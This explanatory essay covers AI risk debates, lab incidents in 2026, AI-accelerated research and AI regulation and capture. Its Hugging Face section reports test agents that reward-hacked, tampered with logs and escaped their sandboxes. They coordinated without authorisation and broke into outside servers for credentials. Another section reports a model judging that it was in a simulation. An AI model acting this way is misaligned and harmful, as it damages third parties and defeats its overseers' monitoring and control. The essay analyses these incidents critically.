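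Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, doubts that current methods will lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that language models learn from text and lack a working model of the physical world, so they can't plan reliably. In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he proposed a different design that would predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them according to built-in objectives, some of which learning could not alter. If he is right, the race to scale up language models won't produce superintelligence, and safety research on those models might not apply to whatever replaces them. His argument is less reassuring about smaller disasters, because an agent doesn't need to understand the physical world to break into a computer.

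David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took a similar view of the evidence in 2025. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he saw gradual improvement and a competitive market rather than the catastrophe others had predicted. Albergotti added that models which still fail at simple tasks will need human supervision for most work. That was a fair description of the models of the time, but it is a reason to expect safety only if people actually supervise them.

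Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer a reply that doesn't assume AI will stay weak. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting society to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way work was done. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

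Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can do only as much harm as its access allows, and they expect people to withhold access to important things until it has proved reliable with less important ones. They would therefore put much of the effort into safeguards outside the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and ways to shut a system down. Since some accidents will happen anyway, they favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few developers, because then a failure at one of them could affect everybody. Their reply is the most persuasive of those given, but it has an important gap. AI companies use their newest models before customers get them, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect anyone from a failure inside the laboratory.

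Others argue that developers learn about safety by releasing AI. OpenAI has long defended releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people discover problems while they are small and society has time to adapt. Users do find faults that testers miss. This supports releasing AI in small steps, with enough time between them to fix what went wrong, but it gives no reason to take those steps as quickly as possible.

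The overhang argument goes further, and Bostrom included it in his list of ways a pause could backfire. Suppose governments halt the training of new models for two years while the world's supply of AI computing power doubles each year. When the halt ends, a developer can use four times as much computing power as before and skip the intermediate models whose failures would have served as warnings. Sam Altman used this idea in 2023 to argue that it would be safer to reach advanced AI early, while there was less spare computing power. The mechanism is plausible, but a government could avoid most of the jump by limiting how fast developers scale up after the halt. A long halt would also make companies less willing to buy chips. The overhang argument is also a reason to worry about building data centres as fast as possible, since that creates computing power that a later breakthrough could use.

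### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test was meant to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not given internet access or permission to contact the others. The agents nevertheless left messages for each other on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test. From 11 July they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

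Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the correct answers by cheating. They had read about the test online and believed that a grader would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's grader didn't check this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents no points.

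OpenAI calls this reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that attempts to probe the testing systems had become more common and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. This closely fits the critics' account of training, since rewarding success also produced a tendency to break out of the test.

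It also answers part of Andreessen's objection, because the agents sought access and credentials whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense. At first there seemed to be little sign that they knew they were doing wrong. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported in July. But records OpenAI published in August show that one agent noted its attack was arguably unauthorised and continued because it might find the solution. Another held back until a second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and a few destroyed material to stop others from transferring private data.

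The most useful evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns the safeguards that OpenAI hadn't switched on. The version of ChatGPT that customers use includes instructions and controls missing from the test. OpenAI later found that these could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. OpenAI also wasn't using its system for monitoring what agents write as they reason. It says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. So fairly ordinary controls might have prevented the attack if OpenAI had used them.

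OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't know what this meant. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't blame competition for any of this, so the case is better evidence that control lags behind capability than that racing was the cause.

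OpenAI did let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the missed warning in May. According to The Decoder, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

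### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's rivals had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists two more cases. Meta said in August that its Muse model had got into another company's systems after someone misconfigured a test. Google said in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

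Anthropic took about three months to notice its first incident, which happened in April. Representative Greg Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company that it began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and he saw no sign that its own systems would have caught the problem. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model correctly inferred that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three break-ins. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs, which Anthropic had not released.

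Incidents occurred at four leading developers, so it is hard to blame the problem on one careless company. All four were testing their models' hacking skills, which involves asking a model to break into systems, sometimes with its usual protections removed. The break-ins therefore show that companies contained their most capable models poorly in the first half of 2026, but they are weaker evidence of how often an agent would break into systems while doing ordinary work for a customer.

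None of this shows that AI is likely to cause extinction. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. They had no plan to harm people or outlast the experiment, they sometimes disrupted one another's work, and engineers shut them down once they understood what was happening. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", but OpenAI's account describes quarrels and defectors. He is more convincing when he says that a more capable group with the same faults could do far more damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but a very different one from human extinction, and the forecast assumes that agents become much more capable while their alignment and the controls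 on them stay about as bad as they were in July.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

After studying Anthropic's research on site for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI is speeding up that research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

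The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but a 2025 METR trial found that people can misjudge this badly. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could help others go faster. He may well be right, but the cuts leave outsiders unable to check the result.

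Sceptics say that talk of AI self-improvement gives machines credit for human work. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* points out that people invented the techniques behind the biggest recent advances, such as letting models reason at length before they answer. METR agrees that people still direct the research. But the argument that faster development is riskier doesn't depend on AI replacing them. If people with AI assistants improve models twice as fast, everyone else has half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. AI assistants might speed up safety research by as much, so safety need not fall further behind capability. Nobody can say whether they have, because there is no agreed way to measure progress in alignment.

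### Calls for a slower pace

People inside the companies had begun to ask for help before METR's report. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow development but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Amodei borrowed the phrase in September and went further, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors, and proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He still thinks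 the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to save a pause for when it is most useful.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the proposal. Donald Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His objection depends on how close America's rivals are and on whether they would slow down too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own because of safety and security concerns. A company can do that when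 it notices a problem, but several companies failed to notice theirs for months, and a company that delays alone risks losing customers to those that don't.

Others doubted Anthropic's sincerity. When it suggested a slowdown in June, Sacks accused it of warning about catastrophe while racing ahead, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric before a stock market launch. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes both. Sacks identified a real inconsistency, although a company can believe that an industry is moving too fast and still fear what would happen if it dropped out alone.

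Some of the slowing has since delayed companies' own models. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and had not resumed it by late August. In September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November, 11 days after its stock market launch, Anthropic said that it would not begin the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

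Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of this but complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised.

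These pauses were too short to test the overhang argument, because a few weeks' worth of extra chips adds little computing power. They were also small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to, stopping completely for six weeks every year would still leave them improving about 1.7 times as fast.

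## Do AI rules protect large companies from competition?

Amodei is asking for a law that would bind his own company. Andreessen argues that large companies want such rules because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. If he is right, a law meant to prevent disasters could reduce the number of AI companies without making the public safer.

### Where the idea of capture comes from

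In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Companies could ask for subsidies instead, but subsidies attract newcomers who take a share, so existing companies often gain more by keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Most people now call Stigler's idea "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

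Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from American railways in the early 1930s. He compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks and found they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways mostly made long hauls that trucks couldn't match, and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana blatantly protected the railways by letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

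The railways used regulation against a substitute for their own product, and professions might do the same to AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because schools, lawyers, healthcare and media companies would have reasons to influence it. It also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. This observation is awkward for Andreessen because it comes from a fellow opponent of central regulation.

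Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the source of Andreessen's Prohibition story, explained how self-interested groups (the bootleggers) get help from sincere ones (the Baptists). The Baptists supply a respectable reason for the law, which in Reason's *Bootleggers and Baptists* is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Yandle had been working at the Federal Trade Commission, and he concluded that industry and labour wanted protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

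His story explains why a law might pass, but not whether the law is bad, because the Baptists might be right about alcohol. Stigler's theory has a similar limit. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts the overwhelming evidence that private interests distort policy, but concludes that regulation is worse than the original problem only in some cases.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. A company's support for a rule is not enough to show capture. Airlines have good reason to support safety standards for all airlines, because a crash at a careless one frightens passengers of the others too. Carpenter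 also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed, so the absence of a rule can also be evidence of capture.

### Andreessen's version

In 2023 Andreessen said that big companies "want a government-protected cartel" in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). He said they were also lobbying for protection against open-source AI. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

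His claim had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A licence is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described. It could be a much greater obstacle than paperwork, because a regulator can refuse to grant it. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source models, and Congress never created the agency. In 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

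Andreessen's other example, the Dodd-Frank banking law, supports his argument better through its effect on small banks than through the biggest banks, which he cites. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, that the law's high financial and administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market, and that drug-approval rules likewise favour large, established firms. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so Dodd-Frank can't be the only cause. Even if Peltzman is right, a rule may still do more good than harm, since safer drugs may be worth some loss of competition.

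*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features of AI that could make regulatory capture more likely: rapid change, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and officials who know much less than the industry. Officials who recognise this gap ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the dominant companies. This is a good reason for governments to employ their own specialists, but we can't infer from it whether the companies will push for stricter or looser rules.

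### How a fixed cost favours size

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run tests and write reports that cost $1 million a year. A startup with revenue of $5 million would spend 20% of it on complying, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.005%. The large company might reasonably support the law, even if it disliked the work, because the law would hurt its small competitors far more.

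Lawmakers can largely remove this effect with a threshold. If the duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, the startup pays nothing, and a company that has just crossed the line pays 0.2%. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses that revenue figure for its main duties. Such exemptions are not unusual. Stigler found that small firms have more influence under regulation than they would in a free market. His example was oil import quotas, which allowed the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%.

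Startups below a threshold may still be affected by a rule. A large developer might pass its costs on to startups that build on its models, and investors might value a startup less if they expect it to face the duty later. Some duties are also a problem even if they cost little. A requirement to monitor every user would rule out open weights, while a requirement to test a model before release would not.

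Nobody has a reliable figure for what AI rules cost, and the published estimates are easy to misuse. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system that the EU's planned AI Act required for high-risk uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, then claimed that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profits. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had such a system and that most uses of AI wouldn't count as high-risk. These figures concern AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so they are of little use in assessing rules for frontier developers.

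The American industry's main estimate has a weaker basis. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws with federal law, known as pre-emption, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, under the association's own assumptions. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on a forecast of how state laws affect adoption, and the estimate is almost no guide to what a company spends on compliance.

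### Evidence from data protection and French labour law

The best-studied recent case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of nearly every size that handle Europeans' personal data.

Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy, which was the law's purpose. Some of the apps that disappeared may have abused people's data, but the loss of bad apps alone can't easily explain such a large fall in new ones.

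Investment also seems to have fallen after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

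Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and analytics. They tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that use of these vendors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, notably those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

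The studies support Andreessen's argument. A broad law with heavy duties for small companies reduced entry and, for a time, helped the large companies it was partly aimed at. The studies are less useful for judging a law that covers only a few frontier developers, because the app makers who left the Play Store were mostly small enough to be exempt under a revenue threshold. The vendor study may be more relevant to such a law, since a hospital worried about its own liability might choose a well-known AI supplier over an exempt startup, just as websites kept Google.

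The fixed-cost argument also counts against a16z's proposal that lawmakers regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. On that argument alone, new duties on use can do more damage to startups than duties on frontier development. A law that requires audits and paperwork from every business using AI to select job applicants would reach thousands of small firms, much as the GDPR did, while a testing duty for developers with more than $500 million in revenue would reach very few. a16z can answer that it prefers laws against specific harms, such as fraud, which cost honest companies little.

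Thresholds can also discourage innovation, as Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found in France. French firms with 50 or more employees had to meet extra labour rules, including setting up a works council. A firm with 48 employees that invented something and grew past the threshold would have to meet them too. Using records of French firms and their patents, the economists found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. Firms there also responded less to growth in demand for their products. The regulations had the same effect as a tax of about 2.5% on profits, and in the economists' model they reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. Incremental improvements declined, with no comparable fall in radical inventions.

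An AI threshold could create a similar incentive. For a company with $500 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, a testing requirement that cost $1 million would take 2% of profits, which is close to the French figure. But the French rules cost firms more as they hired more people, while a fixed testing cost soon becomes negligible for a growing company. A developer whose revenue doubles every year is unlikely to stop at $499 million to save $1 million. It might well stay below the threshold if crossing it gave a regulator the power to block its next model, so the size of this effect depends mostly on which rules apply above the threshold.

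### What AI companies have asked for

If Andreessen's account is right, large AI companies should mostly lobby for strict rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society who had watched companies lobby. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A rule that cost $1 million to follow would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

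The other sceptic said that AI developers weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have large businesses to defend. The sample was also small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, described a more plausible version of Andreessen's worry, in which a large company asks lawmakers to make its existing practices compulsory. This would add little to its own costs, while its competitors would have to catch up.

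SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, gives some evidence of how companies respond when a law is close to passing. It would have put safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Most of the biggest companies clearly didn't think it would help them. But the bill exempted startups, so it offered large companies little protection from them. We therefore can't infer how the same companies would respond to a law that did protect them from startups.

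Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Anthropic endorsed it and noted that leading developers already followed many of the practices it required, which is close to what the former staffer described. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Because of the bill's revenue threshold, Anthropic could gain an advantage over careless rivals of its own size, but hardly any over startups.

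OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. A week later, Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, accused "Big AI" of seeking federal regulation to limit open-source competitors. Another possible motive is to avoid stricter state laws in California and New York. OpenAI wants AI regulated only at the federal level, while Anthropic also supports stronger state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A federal law could add new duties for OpenAI but also free it from stricter state ones, so the call alone doesn't show whether the company wants more regulation or less. To judge a proposed law, we need to know whether small and open developers would face duties they can't meet, and whether weaker federal rules would replace stronger state ones.

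Anthropic has the more obvious conflict of interest over open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei has admitted a ban on Chinese open models would shield his company from competition, but says that this was never his goal and that he has never advocated such a ban. He does want mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tougher action against large-scale distillation. Both could help Anthropic commercially, but under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would also have to show that the public would be better off without the safety tests.

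### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides have spent heavily to elect their preferred lawmakers. Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first big donors to Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who want a single, light national framework for AI. Its advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a plan to talk about issues such as immigration and economic opportunity instead, a tactic that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024.

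The opposing group, Public First, backs stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic was the group's largest known donor and one of the companies it wanted to regulate. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

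| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One light national framework | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by the first post-election count | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is better evidence. He lost his June primary for Congress even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent. Brockman then dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected. In November Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws.

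The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. AI had become unpopular by then, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said it would do society more harm than good.

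Still, lobbying money is probably more effective at stopping a federal law than at passing one. A bill has to get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so opponents need to win at only one stage. This favours whichever side prefers existing law, which at the federal level has mostly meant fewer rules for AI developers.

### Capture in favour of weak rules

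Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about four major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 instances of what they classify as corporate capture. Claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. The count measures how often people make arguments that suit the industry, but such arguments can be true, as the studies of the GDPR suggest. It doesn't show that policy shifted against the public interest or that the companies caused a shift.

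Companies have also lost important fights for weaker rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The industry did better with the White House, which issued an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

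In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the ban, and the administration reversed it within days of his meeting with Trump in July (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). This meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done, because the policy changed in the way Nvidia wanted after Nvidia lobbied for it. However, officials tied the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and people disagree about whether the ban served the public interest.

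In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned earlier that month. Trump confirmed that he had intervened, saying "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (The Straits Times, *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vance acted partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models, but the White House did not comment on the connection (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). Trump is also personally close to Huang, so the reported motive may be only part of the explanation.

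The government was putting pressure on the company, and the administration had supported open weights since at least 2025, so this wasn't capture in Stigler's sense. It fits better with what Wei and colleagues call "cultural capture", in which officials defer to people in an industry because of their status or relationships. Experts in seven of the 17 interviews named status as a channel of influence. A government that thinks its policy depends on one chief executive will find it hard to judge his company's requests independently. Nvidia's interest in open models also goes beyond selling chips. The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement* points out that the company has invested in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, and agreed to buy Hugging Face.

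The same administration told leading developers in the summer of 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Nvidia had wanted such models to avoid extra regulatory hurdles. Nobody has shown that Nvidia's lobbying led to the decision, but it is hard to see how the exemption serves the public, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

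## Is existing law enough for AI developers?

If new rules can end up protecting large companies, governments could rely on existing laws instead. This is the idea behind a16z's call for use-based regulation. Someone who commits fraud with AI would be prosecuted under ordinary fraud law, victims could sue for damages, and lawmakers would add duties for developers only after they had learned from experience where existing law falls short.

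### What existing law can do

Regulators and courts have already applied old laws to AI. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under a law against faking caller identification, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. A federal judge in California has allowed older job applicants to sue Workday, whose software screens applications, under a 1967 age-discrimination law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, whereas the maximum fine under California's law on frontier AI is $1 million per violation.

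Donald Trump took the same approach to hacking in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. He directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud.

Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, also adapts as technology changes. After harm occurs, a court judges whether the company took reasonable care given what it could have known and done at the time, so the standard rises as safety methods improve. Lawmakers who write rules in advance have to guess how the technology will develop. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during negotiations.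 Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, then replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime for AI "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it became law, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That could be true of a rule that listed particular tests or techniques, but a duty to look for dangerous capabilities before release or to report serious accidents would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

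The industry's other complaint is that companies could face fifty different sets of rules. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA, reported by Broadband Breakfast. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, gave an example of how such laws can conflict. Some online safety laws require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He said small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult. This is a serious problem, but his example concerns online services, and use-based rules could conflict in the same way.

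### Where liability falls short

To win damages, a victim normally has to prove that a company's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers and then steals patients' records. The hospital would have to identify the attacker, find out which model they used, get the logs, and show that a more careful developer would have blocked the request. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a competitor's model, and this is harder to disprove when more models can provide that help.

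American courts have given few answers so far. In 2025 a judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before a jury could decide what had caused his death. The EU's revised product liability directive makes such cases easier for claimants. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

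Even a victim with perfect evidence can't collect more than the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a cyber disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would cut society's expected loss by $500 million but the company's by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the largest disasters. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

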